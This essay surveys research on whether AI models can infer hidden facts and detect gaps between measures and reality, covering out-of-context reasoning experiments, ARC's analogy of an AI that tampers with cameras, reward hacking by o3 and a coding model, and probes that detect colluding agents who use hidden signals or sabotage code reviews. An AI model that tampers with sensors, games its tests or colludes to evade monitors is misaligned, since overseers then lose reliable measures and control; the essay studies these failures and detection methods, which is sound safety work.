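A cheating model usually has access to the task and the scoring method, but evidence that an institution is failing may be scattered across thousands of records. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model can combine scattered evidence during training without writing out its reasoning.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances and directions between known cities and five places with names such as "City 50337". They gave about 5,000 examples for each place and used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away. City 50337 was Paris, but this fact was not in any training document. When asked for the places' real names, the models gave the right city 56 percent of the time on average. They also assigned 57 percent probability to the correct local food when the other options came from neighboring countries.

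Another experiment trained models on individual coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90 percent confidence whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. The models were not very accurate at stating a coin's exact bias, but those trained on the 80 percent coin consistently gave more probability to the higher figure. From their answers, the researchers could identify the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. In a third experiment, models saw only whether sums of several hidden bits were odd or even, and GPT-3.5 assigned an average of 80 percent probability to the correct value of each bit.

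The models struggled to state some of the more complex mathematical functions that they had learned to compute. When the training data mixed two functions without naming either, they predicted the outputs almost perfectly but did poorly at identifying the functions. GPT-3.5 essentially failed the city, coin and parity tasks when it had up to 200 of the examples in its prompt and could not reason in writing. *Connecting the Dots* concluded that models of the time were unlikely to make the far more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

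Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, and the models could then say that the code they wrote was insecure, according to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026). *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes research in which models learned more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones when later training examples supported the reliable sources and contradicted the others. A model trained on both official statistics and records of what happened could similarly learn to discount the statistics.

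These results weaken the claim that scattered evidence must stay that way. If a company trains one model on records from all its offices, the model might learn a pattern that no office has seen. But the researchers brought the evidence together and chose training tasks that made the hidden fact useful. If rival companies each train a model on their own records, no model is trained on the full set.

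### A predictor that cannot tell

*Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes how a very capable model might miss a gap between a measure and reality even with all the evidence. ARC imagines an AI that predicts what sensors will show after each possible action and chooses an action whose predicted results look good. Cameras may show smiling people because the people are happy or because somebody has tampered with the cameras. The model predicts the same image either way, and it may have no way to tell which cause led to a particular prediction.

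ARC draws an analogy to Fermat's test for prime numbers, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. The test takes a number n and a smaller number a, multiplies n copies of a together, divides the result by n, and checks whether the remainder is a. Every prime passes. Nearly all other numbers fail for some choice of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because of a numerical coincidence, since no prime divides it twice and subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560 (561 − 1).

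There are 1,229 primes below 10,000 and only seven Carmichael numbers, so someone who used the test to define primes would rarely be wrong about a random number in that range. But if they searched the range for a number greater than 10 that passes the test and is divisible by 5, they would find only the Carmichael numbers 1,105 and 2,465, because no prime fits. Likewise, an AI that searches for an action with an impressive predicted result may choose one that tampers with the cameras if honest ways of getting that result are rare.

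In that case, the predictor "doesn't know" whether the people are real, so training it to answer honestly would not help. Interpretability would fail for the same reason. A researcher could understand every step of the model's calculation, just as mathematicians understand Fermat's test, and still not know what had caused a given prediction. This also complicates Christiano's story about corrupted sensors, in which machines choose plans by forecasting what people will see. To deceive people deliberately, such a machine would have to represent the difference between the images and reality, but it might pick a plan that happens to deceive them without representing that difference.

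ARC acknowledges that the analogy has a weakness, because mathematicians have efficient tests that separate primes from Carmichael numbers. One test looks for positive numbers below n whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. If n is an odd prime, the only such numbers are 1 and n − 1. The Carmichael number 561 fails this test because 67 squared is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1. ARC knew of no case in which two clearly different causes produce the same result and no known efficient method separates them. But people used Fermat's test long before they discovered the better ones, and training might also produce a model that has only the weaker test. The post's author guessed that there was about a 20 percent chance that different causes are always distinguishable in some precise sense that is strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

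ARC mainly hopes that the different causes of a good-looking prediction can be told apart, so that developers can detect an unusual one. If they can't, people could use other AI systems to help install so many sensors that tampering would be harder than doing the job properly. ARC worries that the most capable systems would then try to tamper, with only the balance of physical power to stop them. It might be easier to make sensors good enough that no system could tamper with them by accident. Researchers would then look for signs that a system was trying to tamper, even if its predictor could not distinguish the results of tampering from those of doing the job properly. ARC also suggests defining knowledge precisely and checking that an AI understands its situation well enough to know when it is tampering.

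An AI that tampers without knowing it would be extremely weird, according to ARC, because it would barely understand what a human face is. A failing school would usually leave other traces, such as library records and complaints from employers, and a model could check the test scores against them. The argument is more worrying if AI systems are optimizing everything a model can observe, as in the later stages of Christiano's 2019 scenario.

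### From programming tests to institutions

In most of the experiments on cheating, the gap between the measure and reality arises within one model's own task. The model can read what the user wants, it often sees how the scoring works, and it wrote the solution itself. METR found that cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of tasks where o3 could see the entire scoring function as on METR's other tasks, although the tasks also differed in difficulty and other ways. Beigi and colleagues could identify the cheats because they had a complete set of tests to check which solutions worked.

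The closest institutional equivalent is a gap between the measure and reality that a model creates itself. If a hospital's coding tool adds a diagnosis that the patient's chart contradicts, it might represent both that the patient doesn't have the condition and that the insurer will accept the claim. But the dispute over hospital bills was about whether thousands of diagnoses together still reflected how sick patients were, and a tool that reads one chart at a time may not represent that at all. Researchers would also struggle to train a probe to detect such a failure, because they would need many examples of institutions whose measures had failed and agreement about which ones had.

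The coding experiment counts against one premise of the argument drawn from the Production Web, that training rewards a system for modelling only what helps its own score. The model learned to judge whether programs worked, although its reward depended only on the flawed tests. But for much of training, writing a working program was also a good way to pass those tests. When the researchers switched to random rewards, the share of cheats that the model could fully explain fell from 74 percent towards its starting level of about 15 percent within 70 steps. An institution's model might similarly lose its ability to judge the real outcome if that ability stopped helping it earn rewards, although random rewards are a more extreme change than a proxy that drifts slowly.

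### Reading several models together

If no single model gives a clear reading, researchers can combine readings from several. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* to find AI agents that secretly worked together. They trained a probe on the activations of colluding and honest agents, applied it to each agent in a group of four, and compared five ways of combining the results.

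Two of the methods use only simple arithmetic. Peak Suspicion takes the highest score, and Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Suppose one group scores 2.0, 1.8, 0.2 and 0, and another scores 2.0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Both have a peak of 2.0, but the split is 1.8 in the first group and 1.0 in the second. Deception Split responds more strongly when two agents look suspicious than when only one does.

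The methods worked very well when agents used hidden signals to cheat at blackjack. The best method for each of the four language models tested had an AUROC of at least 0.99, even though the probe was trained on examples from committee discussions. In six other kinds of scenario, such as sabotaging code reviews, the best method caught only 38 percent of the collusion at a threshold that falsely flagged 1 percent of honest groups. If 10 of 1,000 groups were colluding, the method would catch about four of them at that threshold and falsely flag about ten honest groups.

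The results were weaker when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one test, pairs of agents sometimes approved each other's work even though a software bug kept them from checking it properly. Rose and colleagues note that some of these agents may have shown poor judgment rather than colluded.

| Method | What it combines | AUROC without instructions to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score | 0.490 |
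| Deception Split | The highest scores minus the lowest | 0.512 |
| Asymmetry Probe | Mean, variance, range and split of the scores | 0.495 |
| Activation Alignment | Similarity between agents' activations | 0.638 |
| Sorted Concatenation | All agents' activations, in order of score | 0.728 |

No method was best in every test, so designing a monitor would require some idea of the pattern to look for. This also applies to detecting a failed measure. In the threshold example, where there is a gap if at least three of four bits are 1, researchers can combine the weak traces in the four systems by counting how many systems have an estimate of 1/2. This count gives the right answer every time, while taking only the highest estimate would nearly always raise an alarm. If each probe reads its system's bit correctly 90 percent of the time, the count still gives the right verdict about 87 percent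 of the time, compared with 69 percent for always answering that there is no gap.

In the parity example, adding up the systems' scores for the gap doesn't help detect it, because each system's estimate is 1/2 whether or not there is a gap. A researcher would instead have to use one probe to find which question bank the pupils practised on and another to find which bank the exam board left unused, then compare the two. If each probe is right 90 percent of the time, the comparison is right 82 percent of the time, because it is also right when both probes are wrong. With four systems and a gap whenever the number of 1s is odd, accuracy falls to about 70 percent. With forty systems, it is barely above 50 percent.

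A similarity measure like Activation Alignment might detect the mismatch directly, but only if both systems encoded the question banks the same way. Otherwise, the researcher would have to know which facts to compare. Anthropic's method for turning activations into text could suggest some of those facts, if the researcher had access to the internals of both the tutoring company's system and the exam board's.
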